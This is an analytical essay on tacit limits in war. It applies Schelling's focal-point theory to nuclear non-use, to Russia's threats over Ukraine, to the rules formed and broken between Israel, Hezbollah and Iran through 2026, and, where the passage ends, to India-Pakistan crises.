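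In *Escalation and Nuclear Option*, a 1965 RAND Corporation memorandum, the strategist Bernard Brodie defended nuclear use on different grounds. He agreed that a general war would probably grow out of an isolated regional conflict. But he thought people overestimated the chance of uncontrolled escalation after a deliberate attack, and he wanted governments to prepare a very different response to such an attack than to fighting that broke out by accident. A government that attacks on purpose has calculated the risks and can calculate them again. In Brodie's view, a small nuclear strike might persuade it that it had misjudged its opponent, giving it every reason to stop. His argument relies on fear rather than on a particular limit on nuclear use, so it doesn't require the two sides to guess the same one.

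### The case for stopping at zero

Schelling thought nuclear weapons were different because a tradition set them apart. Bows and arrows also kill and maim, he pointed out, but nobody bans them, because everyone expects armies to use them if they are useful. People expected nuclear weapons to stay unused, even though governments said they were ready to use them. He thought the growing variety of nuclear weapons made a limit of zero more important, because that variety left no other natural place to set a limit.

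Morton Halperin, who wrote a book on arms control with Schelling, developed the argument in *Limited War in the Nuclear Age* (1963). He also doubted that the West would gain from using nuclear weapons, since its enemies could use them too.

Robert McNamara, secretary of defence from 1961, and his adviser Alain Enthoven used the argument to call for larger conventional forces. McNamara told Congress in 1963 that tactical nuclear use need not lead to global war, but that what followed would be "a vast unknown." Enthoven could see no obvious firebreak between the smallest nuclear weapon and all-out war. Even a war that stayed limited might destroy the countries it was meant to save. In 1955 a NATO air exercise called Carte Blanche simulated 335 nuclear explosions, mostly over Germany, and the planners estimated 1.7 million German dead.

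Their policy needed an army that could hold its ground without nuclear weapons. Enthoven's analysts argued that NATO could afford one, because earlier estimates had counted 175 Soviet divisions without allowing for how small or undermanned many of them were.

Many Europeans thought the firebreak would make war more likely. If Moscow believed that NATO would try hard to keep a war conventional, it might risk an attack, and the war would be fought in Europe while American and Soviet territory stayed off limits. We can illustrate this worry with invented figures.

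| | Weak firebreak | Firm firebreak |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a Soviet attack | 1% | 4% |
| Chance that an attack leads to nuclear use | 50% | 10% |
| Overall chance of nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Overall chance of a war that stays conventional | 0.5% | 3.6% |

An American might accept the firm firebreak because it slightly lowered the risk of nuclear war, while a West German would see that it raised the risk of a conventional war in his own towns sevenfold. The two could agree that "no nuclear weapons" was the clearest limit and still disagree about whether to advertise it. In 1967 NATO adopted "flexible response," which called for a conventional defence at first but left open when the alliance would use nuclear weapons.

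The Soviet government rejected the idea of limited nuclear war. *Military Strategy* (1962), a Soviet book edited by Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky, held that a war between the nuclear powers would inevitably become general. The government had a good reason to promote this view, since it undermined NATO's threat to use a few nuclear weapons against a stronger Soviet army. But the view was probably more than propaganda, because a 1964 Warsaw Pact plan for the front in Czechoslovakia provided for 131 nuclear missiles and bombs. If Soviet commanders expected no limit after first use, they would not have observed an American ceiling of 500 kilotons.

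### What Schelling advised

The appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict* argues that governments can strengthen or weaken the firebreak by how they talk and act, because the distinction between nuclear and other weapons lies in shared expectations and not in what the weapons do. Schelling thought an agreement to suspend nuclear tests, or even a long public discussion of one, would strengthen it. He thought a government that wanted more freedom to use nuclear weapons should make them seem ordinary, for example by digging canals and harbours with "nuclear dynamite" in poor countries, or by setting off real explosions there to train friendly troops to survive them.

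Both superpowers later tried peaceful nuclear explosions. The United States carried out 27 between 1961 and 1973, and the Soviet Union more than a hundred. These explosions don't seem to have made nuclear weapons more acceptable in war. But they aren't a very good test of Schelling's claim, because most were underground and inside the two countries' own territory, and both governments had by then signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere.

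Schelling expected the main inhibition to disappear with the first use. A government could not use nuclear weapons where they were convenient and then count on both sides to abstain in the next war. He warned that other limits might disappear too. Navies, for example, might be treating some ships as off limits only because everyone assumed the war would stay conventional.

Schelling also thought that any first use of nuclear weapons would start a second contest, over the rules for using them afterwards. If the United States used them to defend Quemoy, the precedents this set would matter more than the fate of the island. China or the Soviet Union would choose a reply mainly to avoid looking submissive, regardless of its effect on the invasion. He compared this to a teacher whose pupil pulls a knife during a quarrel, and who then has to think more about how to behave when someone pulls a knife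 than about the original quarrel.

Schelling therefore didn't think zero was the only possible limit. If no limit could hold after the first explosion, there would be no rules left to bargain over. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, he advised officials that if they ever used nuclear weapons in Europe, they should use a few to show resolve and bargain, rather than try to win the battle with them. Some later limits, such as using the weapons only at sea, only on the user's own territory, or never on cities, would also differ in kind from the alternatives. Kissinger's proposal to protect open cities was therefore a better candidate than his limit of 500 kilotons. No war has tested any of these limits.

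Preparing these fallback limits weakens the "no nuclear weapons" limit, because countries keep to it partly out of fear that no other limit would hold. If a government convinced its enemy that nuclear war at sea would stay at sea, it might save both countries from disaster after a first use, but it would also make that first use less frightening.

### Why has nobody used one since 1945?

Governments have avoided nuclear use for more than eighty years, and scholars offer several explanations besides Schelling's. Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), argues that leaders came to regard nuclear use as wrong and eventually almost unthinkable. T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), describes a weaker restraint, in which leaders consider using the weapons but worry about their country's reputation and about setting a precedent. The simplest explanation is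 fear of retaliation. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Where restraint should be weakest | What one use would do |
|---|---|---|
| Focal point | Where another obvious limit is available, or the war has no limits left to protect | Remove the limit, unless the response quickly restores it |
| Taboo | Where leaders do not share the moral belief | Bring condemnation, but the belief could survive |
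| Tradition | Where vital interests outweigh reputation | Weaken the tradition badly |
| Deterrence | Against an enemy with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear protector | Change little between states that can retaliate |

Deterrence in the narrow sense, fear that the opponent will reply in kind, explains the non-use of nuclear weapons poorly. The Soviet Union didn't use them in Afghanistan, nor did Britain against Argentina or China against Vietnam, although none of those opponents could have replied in kind. But the weapons may also have had little military use in these wars. In 1966 four scientists who studied the question for the Pentagon found that tactical nuclear weapons would gain the United States little in Vietnam. They added that American bases would be very vulnerable if the Soviet Union or China gave such weapons to the other side.

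The Korean War is a problem for explanations that rely on norms, because there was hardly any tradition of non-use yet to protect. In his 2005 Nobel lecture, Schelling named the retreat to Pusan as the first occasion after 1945 when nuclear weapons might have been used, and described the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flying to Washington to plead against it. (Attlee actually went in December 1950, after China had intervened.) Schelling could not recall American officials worrying much about showing that the weapons were usable. Washington had a small stockpile that it wanted to keep for a war with the Soviet Union, and its allies objected to using the weapons. These reasons may have produced the first cases of non-use, which then became the precedent. If so, the focal point is a better explanation of why the restraint lasted than of why it began.

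Later cases fit a taboo more closely. Dulles had talked openly of getting rid of the inhibition against nuclear weapons, but Tannenwald found that American leaders hardly considered using them in the 1991 war against Iraq. The United States won that war easily without them, however, so the case gives little evidence about whether its leaders thought nuclear use unthinkable. Schelling regarded the tradition of non-use as an asset that could be lost, and in the lecture he ranked preserving it alongside extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

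### What survey experiments found

Researchers have tried to measure the taboo by asking Americans about hypothetical crises. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked whether the United States should destroy a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory with conventional or nuclear weapons. They varied how likely each strike was to succeed but kept the expected civilian deaths the same. When the strikes were equally likely to work, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear one. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work, about half did. People who opposed nuclear use mostly feared setting a precedent that might lead other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

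Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, recreated something like Truman's 1945 choice. In their imaginary war, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 people, the same toll as Pearl Harbor (*Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, The National Interest). The United States can either continue a ground invasion that will kill 20,000 American soldiers or bomb an Iranian city and kill 100,000 civilians. According to *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, Sagan and Valentino's later reply, 56% of a representative sample preferred the nuclear strike. In a separate group, 67% preferred a conventional strike that would kill the same number.

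The difference of 11 percentage points is a rough measure of how much the weapon itself mattered. The effect is real but small, and far from an absolute prohibition. The number of victims seemed to matter even less. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* also reports how many people would approve of a nuclear attack, which is a looser test than preferring one. Approval was 60% whether the attack would kill 100,000 civilians or two million. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that the approval for killing two million was the study's most shocking finding.

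In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) repeated the Iran scenario with 2,957 American adults in autumn 2024, varying the number of soldiers at risk. When the text mentioned no American deaths, 13.8% preferred a strike killing 100,000 civilians. Support passed 20% when 100 soldiers were at risk and reached 50% at 40,000. For a strike killing two million, it rose only from 14.8% to 35.9%. The larger civilian toll reduced support mainly when more than 8,000 soldiers were at risk.

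The researchers also asked everyone to choose again, this time with both nuclear strikes available. Among people who had first seen only the strike that would kill two million, the share choosing a nuclear option rose, because some accepted the smaller strike once they could compare the two. Among those who had seen the smaller strike first, the share barely changed, from 31.6% to 32.2%. Offering a range of nuclear options can therefore lead some people to choose a nuclear strike when they would have refused if the only one available were the larger. This counts against the view that a wider choice of weapons strengthens the limit of no nuclear use.

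Support in this study never exceeded 50%, even with twice as many soldiers at risk as in the 2015 survey, but the samples differ too much to show that opinion has changed. The later sample came from an online panel, with equal numbers of men and women and roughly equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. People who endorsed at least five of eight punitive views, such as support for the death penalty, were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as those who endorsed none or one.

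Other researchers are more hopeful, or doubt that such surveys measure much. Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, repeated a key question from the Iran study with variations and concluded that most Americans would probably oppose targeting civilians in a real case. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) objected that invented crises have no real political stakes, and based their own experiment on Donald Trump's remarks about nuclear weapons during the 2016 campaign. Foreign opinion might also restrain a government, but Schwartz (2024) found less evidence of this than strategists had assumed. In his American and Indian surveys, described in Lawfare, between 37% and 54% of respondents supported nuclear use, and support was no lower when an ally or partner carried out the strike. None of the targets in his scenarios had nuclear weapons.

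These results are evidence against a taboo among the American public. They are weaker evidence against Schelling's argument, because a focal point depends on what each side expects the other to do, and the surveys asked people what they wanted. Respondents in the Iran scenarios also made a single decision about an enemy that could not retaliate in kind, with no later war to consider. The finding closest to Schelling's argument is the fear of precedent in the 2013 study. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article in *International Organization*, goes further and calls the survey research theoretically flawed as a guide to non-use.

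### A line drawn by weapon or by damage

"No nuclear weapons" forbids a type of weapon, regardless of how much damage it does. In the 1960s the American army had a nuclear weapon called the Davy Crockett with a yield as low as 10 or 20 tons of TNT. The largest conventional bomb that the United States dropped on Afghanistan in 2017 had a yield of about 11 tons. The rule forbids the first and permits the second, although their yields are similar. It would also permit an attack like the fire-bombing of Tokyo in March 1945, which killed about as many people as the Hiroshima bomb.

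By Schelling's argument, enemies can settle on a rule based on weapons more easily than one based on effects, because the weapon-based rule doesn't depend on the amount of damage. An effects-based rule seems more reasonable in that similar damage would be treated alike, but the enemies would have to agree on how much damage was too much, and they might not know how much an attack had done until days later.

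Accurate conventional weapons strain this rule because they can destroy a bomber, a silo or an early-warning radar, which leaves the victim less able to retaliate. The attacker may think it has respected the firebreak, while the victim may think it is losing its deterrent and must use its remaining weapons soon or not at all. Some governments have therefore announced thresholds based on the effects of an attack. Russia's 2020 policy allowed a nuclear response to an attack, even a conventional one, on sites essential to its nuclear forces, and the American nuclear review of 2018 contained a similar warning.

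Ukraine has tested the Russian version. In May 2024 its drones struck a radar at Armavir, part of Russia's warning system against nuclear attack. On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine hid drones in lorries, drove them deep into Russia and hit long-range bombers at several airfields. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed around half of those. Some of the aircraft were of types that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia replied with further conventional missile and drone attacks.

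### Russia's threats over Ukraine

President Vladimir Putin began the invasion in February 2022 by warning outsiders of consequences they had never seen, and within days he ordered his nuclear forces onto special alert. The danger seemed greatest that autumn, when Russian troops were retreating. Putin annexed four Ukrainian regions, promised to defend them by all available means and said he wasn't bluffing. American officials privately warned Moscow of catastrophic consequences, and China publicly opposed nuclear threats. In November Russia abandoned the city of Kherson, which it had just declared part of its territory, without using a nuclear weapon.

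In August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region and held part of it for months. In the appendix, Schelling had predicted that Moscow would have to respond dramatically to even a modest crossing. Russia sent reinforcements, and later North Korean soldiers, but kept the war conventional. This case differs somewhat from the one Schelling imagined, which involved Western troops.

Russia then lowered its declared threshold for using nuclear weapons. Under a policy that Putin approved on 19 November 2024, Russia treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with the support of a nuclear state as a joint attack by both. The policy also allows a nuclear response to conventional aggression that critically threatens Russia's sovereignty or territorial integrity. The earlier version had required a threat to the state's existence. Ukraine fired American-made ballistic missiles into Russia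 the same day the new policy was approved. Two days later, Russia struck the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with a new missile that can carry nuclear warheads but was fitted with conventional ones.

Russia's stated limits on the range of Western missiles and the defence of annexed land gave way one after another, but the limit of no nuclear weapons held. NATO governments also kept to a limit on the kind of help they gave, sending tanks, missiles and aircraft but no openly acknowledged combat units, much as the United States gave France equipment but no soldiers in Indochina. Schelling would expect limits that mark a difference in kind to hold while others gave way. But Russia may never have meant its other warnings, and a nuclear strike on scattered Ukrainian troops might have achieved little. Deterrence, reputation and military usefulness all favoured restraint, so we cannot tell from the war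 which mattered most.

His advice about talk and action applies to what the two largest nuclear powers have done since. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, though his energy secretary said a few days later that they would not involve nuclear explosions. New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026. Only negotiators could have arrived at its ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads. The halt in testing is closer to the kind of limit Schelling thought states could keep without a treaty in force. When Trump spoke, no country had carried out a confirmed nuclear explosion since North Korea did in 2017.

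## How did tacit rules form and fail between Israel, Hezbollah and Iran?

Today's governments inherited the limit against using nuclear weapons, but Israel, Iran and Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia party and militia that Iran arms and funds, have had to make their own limits during the fighting. Over three decades they made several and broke most of them. They also argued about these limits in public, which helps show whether a side that holds back is keeping a rule or has other reasons, a question that earlier wars left open. Two enemies probably share a rule if both treat the same act as a breach and each replies in a way that shows the other where it means to stop.

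### Civilians in southern Lebanon

In the early 1990s Israel occupied a strip of southern Lebanon that it called the security zone. Hezbollah attacked Israeli soldiers there and sometimes fired unguided Katyusha rockets into northern Israel. In July 1993 Israel bombarded southern Lebanon for a week, until the United States, working partly through Syria, arranged an oral understanding. Hezbollah would not fire into Israel, and Israel would not attack Lebanese civilians. The understanding still allowed both sides to attack each other's fighters in the security zone.

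This was the sort of limit Schelling expected, since it allowed any amount of one kind of fighting and none of another. But nobody had settled what counted as a breach. Hezbollah thought it could fire rockets into Israel whenever Israel killed Lebanese civilians, while Israel thought it could fire back at fighters who attacked from villages. On 30 March 1996 an Israeli missile killed two civilians in the village of Yater. Israel called it a mistake, but Hezbollah fired rockets anyway. It did so again on 9 April, after a bomb killed a Lebanese boy and Israel denied planting it. Israel then attacked Lebanon for 16 days. Its shells hit a United Nations compound at Qana and killed more than 100 civilians sheltering there. According to UN figures cited in a Washington Institute research note, the fighting left over 200 civilians dead and 400 wounded.

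The *Israel-Lebanon Ceasefire Understanding* (1996) wrote down the rule and closed some of its gaps. Armed groups in Lebanon would not attack Israel with any weapon, Israel would not fire at civilians in Lebanon, and nobody would launch attacks from populated areas. Each party kept a right of self-defence, but only "without violating this understanding." The United States, France, Syria, Lebanon and Israel formed a group to hear complaints.

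Both sides kept breaking the rule. In July 1997 the monitoring group warned them both, according to JTA's *Lebanon monitoring group cites Israel and Hezbollah* (1997), after Lebanon complained that Israeli shelling had killed three civilians and Israel complained about rockets. The complaints are good evidence that the two sides recognised the same rule, because each accused the other under the same text, but weaker evidence of tacit bargaining, since American diplomats had drafted the terms. The understanding is closer to Schelling's puzzle about the lost $16, in which the owner and the finder both accepted the only proposal they had heard.

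### Shebaa Farms and the misjudgement of 2006

Israel left southern Lebanon in May 2000, and the UN certified that it had withdrawn completely. Hezbollah disagreed because Israel still held the Shebaa Farms, about 25 square kilometres of hillside captured with Syria's Golan Heights in 1967. The UN regards the area as Syrian, while Lebanon claims it. In the six years after the withdrawal, Hezbollah made most of its attacks there. The area had little military value, but Hezbollah maintained that it differed in kind from the rest of the border because it was occupied Lebanese land.

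Israel never agreed that Hezbollah could attack its soldiers in the Shebaa Farms, though it usually replied with limited force. It did not invade when Hezbollah seized three soldiers there in October 2000, but it bombed Syrian radar stations in Lebanon twice in 2001 after attacks in the area. Israel had ended an unpopular occupation of southern Lebanon shortly before a Palestinian uprising began in September 2000, so it had good reasons to avoid a second front, whatever it thought of Hezbollah's rule about where to attack. The record shows that Hezbollah confined its attacks to the area and that Israel tolerated this, but not that both sides accepted a shared limit.

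On 12 July 2006 Hezbollah fighters crossed a different part of the border, killed three Israeli soldiers and captured two more. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert called the raid an act of war and began a campaign that lasted 34 days and killed about 1,100 people in Lebanon and 160 Israelis. According to the Israeli security institute INSS (2017), neither side had intended this escalation. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said afterwards that he would not have ordered the capture if he had thought there was even a 1% chance of such a war.

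He had apparently treated Israel's earlier restraint as a rule. But this raid was outside the disputed area, Israel had new leaders, and Palestinian fighters had captured another Israeli soldier near Gaza less than three weeks before. If Israel had been holding back for its own reasons, Hezbollah could not predict from that restraint how Israel would act once those reasons changed.

### The "equations"

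After the war, Nasrallah began announcing his limits in advance as what he called "equations." In February 2010 he said that Hezbollah would hit Tel Aviv if Israel hit Beirut's southern suburbs, and would answer an attack on Lebanon's airport, ports or refineries with one on Israel's. Matching targets by type spares both sides from guessing how much damage is too much. By contrast, General Gadi Eisenkot, who commanded Israel's northern front, promised in 2008 to use disproportionate force against any village that fired on Israel.

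The border stayed fairly quiet for 17 years. Sobelman, in *Learning to Deter*, attributes the first ten to careful communication of capabilities and resolve. An article in The National Interest, *Deterrence Has Kept Hezbollah and Israel At Bay for 10 Years*, adds that Hezbollah had learned from the 2006 war that weapons alone would not make an enemy respect limits once a war began. Samaan gives a simpler explanation, that both sides expected the next war to be devastating and neither could rule out retaliation. This fear explains why they wanted to avoid a war, but not how they knew when a particular exchange was over.

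In January 2015 an Israeli air strike in Syria killed six Hezbollah members and an Iranian general. Ten days later Hezbollah killed two Israeli soldiers near the Shebaa Farms and sent word through UN peacekeepers that it did not want to escalate further. Israel let the matter rest. In September 2019, after Israeli strikes in Syria and Beirut, Hezbollah fired anti-tank missiles across the border and hit nobody. Israel flew soldiers with fake wounds to hospital by helicopter, and Hezbollah announced that it had caused casualties. Both sides had stopped firing by the time the deception came out. The deception is some of the best evidence that the two sides shared a rule, because it would have been pointless unless Israel understood what retaliation Hezbollah thought it was owed.

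The tacit rules between Israel and Hezbollah did not stay fixed. Schweitzer, Mizrahi and Shapira (2023) thought that Hezbollah saw a chance to set new ones. They cited its threats during the offshore gas negotiations, the rockets it let Palestinian groups fire from Lebanon in 2021 and 2022, and an attempted attack in March 2023 at Megiddo Junction, well inside Israel.

### From October 2023 to the collapse

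The day after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Hezbollah opened fire in solidarity with the Palestinians. Its first targets were three Israeli positions in the Shebaa Farms. Hezbollah had rockets that could reach any point in Israel, more than 130,000 of them according to estimates in *Hezbollah's Modus Operandi of Combat with Israel* by UANI, an advocacy group opposed to Iran's government. But it began in the one place where both sides were used to its attacks. The firing soon spread along the border, though within limits that each side then stretched.

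| | At first | How Hezbollah stretched it | How Israel stretched it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Mostly a few kilometres from the border | Drones aimed at a base near Tel Aviv (August 2024) | Air strikes near Baalbek, about 100 km from the border (February 2024) |
| Targets | Mostly soldiers, fighters and their positions | Border towns that most residents had left | Commanders, including some in Beirut |
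| Weapons | Anti-tank missiles, short-range rockets, artillery, air strikes | Heavier rockets and explosive drones | Booby-trapped pagers and radios (September 2024) |

In January 2024 Israel killed a Hamas leader, Saleh al-Arouri, in Beirut's southern suburbs. Under Nasrallah's 2010 equation, Hezbollah should have hit Tel Aviv, but it fired 62 rockets at an air-control base about eight kilometres from the border. In July a rocket killed twelve children and teenagers in the Golan town of Majdal Shams. Israel and the United States blamed Hezbollah, which denied responsibility. Israel then killed Hezbollah's senior military commander, Fuad Shukr, in Beirut. Hezbollah waited almost four weeks before launching more than 300 rockets and drones. Nasrallah said it had deliberately aimed at military sites and avoided civilians. Israel said its aircraft had stopped a larger attack just before it began.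 Both sides signalled that the exchange was over.

Within a month Israel had abandoned the limits. It made the return of about 60,000 evacuated residents of the north a war aim. On 17 and 18 September it set off explosives hidden in thousands of Hezbollah's pagers and radios. Nasrallah said Israel had crossed every red line. On 23 September Israeli air strikes killed more than 500 people, according to Lebanon's health ministry, about as many as eleven months of exchanges had killed in Lebanon. Four days later Israel killed Nasrallah, and on 1 October it invaded Lebanon.

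The theory explains the slow widening quite well. There was no obvious line between a strike 8 km from the border and one 12 km away, and each step became the starting point for the next. The theory is less able to explain the collapse. After eleven months of widening, the limits collapsed in ten days, the sharp ones along with the vague ones. Israel's defence minister, Yoav Gallant, had argued for a major attack on Hezbollah as early as October 2023, and President Biden had talked Netanyahu out of it. After the Hamas attack, many Israelis would no longer accept an armed enemy on the border, however predictable its fire. Hezbollah refused to stop shooting until there was a ceasefire in Gaza, so Israel could not get the limit it wanted, which was no fire at all. Once Israel believed it could cripple Hezbollah without suffering unbearable losses, it no longer preferred a limited war, and a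 clearer line would probably not have saved the old rules.

Hezbollah seems to have noticed this too late. It went on tailoring its replies to a bargain that Israel was preparing to leave.

### Truces on different terms

A ceasefire took effect on 27 November 2024, but Israel continued to strike Lebanon almost daily, saying that it was enforcing the terms. Hezbollah responded on 2 December by firing two mortar rounds at the Shebaa Farms as what it called a warning, and then held its fire for fifteen months. It had lost most of its leaders and its supply route through Syria, so it held back more out of weakness than because of a tacit rule.

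Hezbollah started firing again on 2 March 2026, two days after the United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader. Hezbollah called the attack a defensive act after more than a year of Israeli strikes, while Israel called it a declaration of war and invaded again. The next truce began on 16 April. Under the text in L'Orient Today's *Full text of the cease-fire agreement between Lebanon and Israel* (2026), Israel may act at any time against "planned, imminent, or ongoing attacks." The 1996 understanding had required self-defence to stay within its rules, but the 2026 truce did not restrict Israel's right to self-defence, and Israel alone judged what Hezbollah was planning.

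American and Qatari negotiators, with Iranian help, arranged another ceasefire in June, as Ben Kimon (2026) reported in *Israel, Hezbollah agree to new ceasefire, US official says*. A framework agreement a week later provided for Israel to withdraw in stages while the Lebanese army took over. Eurasia Review's *A Little Headroom In Lebanon* (2026), an opinion piece, notes that by mid-November nobody had certified any of the first zones as free of Hezbollah's weapons, and that the parties had no agreed way to check. In November, Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, said Israeli troops would stay until Hezbollah disarmed, according to Shafaq News' *Israel ties withdrawal to Hezbollah, Hamas disarmament* (2026).

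*"Israeli" Forces Launch Fresh Airstrikes, Attacks Across Southern Lebanon* (2026), from Hezbollah's outlet Al-Ahed News, listed air strikes and shelling around more than a dozen places on 1 December alone. Magid's *Israeli, Lebanese military officials to meet next week* (2026) reported that talks between Israel and Lebanon had stalled because Israel thought Beirut was doing too little to disarm Hezbollah, while Beirut thought Israel's attacks were making disarmament harder. In 1997, by contrast, the two governments had accused each other of breaking the same promise.

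### Israel and Iran come into the open

For years Israel sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, killed its scientists and bombed its forces in Syria. Iran armed Israel's enemies and attacked ships with Israeli connections. Neither openly attacked the other's territory from its own. Both governments tolerated a good deal of violence as long as neither had to acknowledge it, as with the Soviet pilots over Korea.

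On 1 April 2024 an air strike destroyed a building in Iran's diplomatic compound in Damascus and killed several officers of the Revolutionary Guards, the force that runs Iran's missiles and its foreign allies. Israel did not formally claim the strike, though its military spokesman said the building was a disguised military base. Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, said an attack on a consulate was an attack on Iranian soil. On the night of 13 April Iran attacked Israel directly for the first time, launching about 300 drones and missiles. Israel, the United States and others shot down nearly all of them. Iran's foreign minister said neighbouring countries had received 72 hours' notice, which American officials denied. The drones took hours to arrive in any case, and while they were still in the air Iran's mission to the UN announced that the matter "can be deemed concluded."

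The head of the Guards then declared a "new equation," under which Iran would answer an attack on its people anywhere with one launched from its own territory. Israel did not accept this. On 19 April, Israel damaged an air-defence radar near Isfahan, close to important nuclear sites, and kept quiet about it. Iranian officials spoke of a few small drones, and Iran did not retaliate. Both governments knew what had happened and played it down, so they evidently both wanted to end the exchange and understood how to do it, but they had not agreed on a rule about what would start the next one.

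Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles at Israel on 1 October 2024, after Israel had killed Nasrallah in Beirut and, in July, the Hamas leader Ismail Haniyeh in Tehran. Iran gave little warning and said that it had aimed only at military and security sites. Biden publicly urged Israel to spare Iran's nuclear and oil sites, and on 26 October Israel hit mainly air defences and missile factories. Israel's restraint resembled a distinct limit, though Iran had promised nothing in return and Israel was mostly respecting the wishes of the ally that supplied its weapons and helped to shoot down Iran's missiles. Israel also didn't spare the nuclear programme entirely, since Netanyahu later said that the raid had damaged a component of it.

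### Fourteen missiles for fourteen bombs

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites that it had mostly avoided until then, and killed Iran's top commanders and several nuclear scientists. Netanyahu said that Iran was close to being able to build a bomb, while Iran denied wanting one. The attack was preventive action, which is force or sabotage intended to stop a rival from becoming stronger. A limit is especially likely to fail when it protects what one side fears. The nuclear sites were as distinct as any target in Iran, but that did not protect them. Iran replied with hundreds of missiles, many of them aimed at cities. When Israel hit a gas plant and fuel depots, Iran hit the refinery at Haifa.

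The United States joined the war on 22 June, dropping 14 very large bombs on two Iranian nuclear sites and firing cruise missiles at a third. The next day Iran fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, and killed nobody. Iran's security council pointed out that the number of missiles matched the number of bombs. President Trump thanked Iran for giving early notice and announced a ceasefire within hours.

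This is the strongest case of mutual recognition between these governments. Iran chose a reply that Washington could understand, told it when to expect the missiles, and explained the number, and Trump publicly accepted the reply as the end of the matter. Fourteen is an arbitrary number, but it stood out because the Americans had just used it, much as a half share stands out because it is equal. Iran had done something similar after the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020. It gave warning before it fired at an American base in Iraq, and both sides stopped there. Even so, the episode shows only how to end a round of fighting. Iran had few good options for a bigger reply, and the ceasefire included no rule about its nuclear programme.

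### The war of 2026

On 28 February 2026, during negotiations with Iran, the United States and Israel attacked hundreds of targets and killed Khamenei. Trump said the aim was regime change. Katz called the attack pre-emptive, and Iran denied that it had planned to strike first. In 2025 Iran had been able to treat the American raid as a single blow, but a government that expects its enemies to overthrow it has little reason to keep a war small. This time Iran fired within hours at Israel and at cities and American bases across the Gulf, and it stopped most traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the world's oil.

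Some limits appeared anyway, though few lasted. In March the United States bombed military sites on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal, but spared the oil facilities, a choice Trump attributed to "decency." On 18 March Israel struck Iran's largest gas field with American coordination, and Iran attacked a gas plant in Qatar in return. Three days later the United States bombed the Natanz nuclear site, and Iran struck Dimona, the town beside Israel's nuclear research centre. Iran's replies hit the same kinds of target, as under Nasrallah's equations, but they spread the war to new places and did not stop it. On 7 April, after more strikes on Kharg, Iran announced an end to its restraint over the region's oil, although it had already attacked refineries and gas plants in the Gulf.

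Pakistan mediated a truce that began on 8 April. Iran and the mediators said it covered Lebanon, but Israel and the United States said it did not, and Israel bombed Lebanon heavily the same day. On 7 June, Iran tried to enforce its interpretation by firing missiles at Israel after an Israeli strike near Beirut. AP (2026) reported that Israel hit back and that by the next day both appeared to have stopped, though each warned it was ready to resume. The Irish Times' *Israel and Iran end latest outbreak of fighting* (2026) credits Trump's intervention, so the pause is doubtful evidence that the two had found a stopping place by themselves.

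The United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war on 17 June. It failed on 8 July, when Iran attacked three merchant ships in the strait and American aircraft hit about 80 targets in reply. The two governments were following different rules for the strait. Washington treats it as open to all shipping. Iran claims the right to decide who passes, and when three tankers hit mines in November, its navy blamed them for breaking its regulations, according to CityNews' *Iran rules out talks with US until its 7 conditions are met* (2026). Both rules are simple, but passage that Washington considers lawful can be a provocation to Iran.

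By the autumn the exchanges had become smaller. Trump described an American strike on an air-defence system on Qeshm Island as "minor" in The Times of Israel's *Trump says US launched 'minor' strikes on Iran*, and Iranian officials said another strike there had done no serious damage. A week later, The Times of Israel's *Trump says he'd consider it a defeat* (2026) reported that the Guards claimed to have hit an American radar in Bahrain in return for an attack on a telecommunications tower. The Americans said they had shot down the Iranian drones and suffered no damage. The pattern resembles a tacit rule that allows small attacks on military equipment around the Gulf. But American restraint could also be explained by Trump's promise not to resume major strikes before the November elections and by his forces' shortage of interceptor missiles. He still raised the possibility of a larger attack,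 mentioning 38 bridges as possible targets in an interview summarised in Hindustan Times' *US-Iran war LIVE*. Qatar, which was carrying messages between the two sides, said its mediation was preventing a wider war.

Meanwhile, on 7 November, the Revolutionary Guards lifted a limit Iran had set for itself. For years Iran had said it would not build ballistic missiles with a range of more than 2,000 km, enough to reach Israel but not most of Europe. Nobody had offered anything in exchange for this limit, and Iran could drop it without breaking an understanding. Later that month its chief negotiator warned that Iran would widen the war geographically if its enemies made "a mistake," but did not say what would count as one.

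## Which thresholds have India and Pakistan observed since 1999?

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. ORF America, an affiliate of an Indian think tank, counts six major crises between the two countries since then. The first, a war at Kargil in 1999, was the bloodiest. But India's response was more forceful and reached further into Pakistani-held territory in 2019 than in 2016, and in 2025 than in 2019.

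| Crisis | What set it off | What India did | Where India still stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999, Kargil | Pakistani troops seized heights on the Indian side of Kashmir | Attacked them from the ground and the air | At the Line of Control |
| 2001–02 | Gunmen attacked India's parliament | Mobilised its army | At the Line of Control and the border |
| 2008 | Gunmen killed 166 people in Mumbai | Took no military action | At the Line of Control and the border |
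| 2016 | Militants killed 19 soldiers at Uri | Raided across the Line of Control | Within Kashmir |
| 2019 | A bomber killed 40 paramilitary police at Pulwama | Bombed a site near Balakot, beyond Kashmir | At militant targets |
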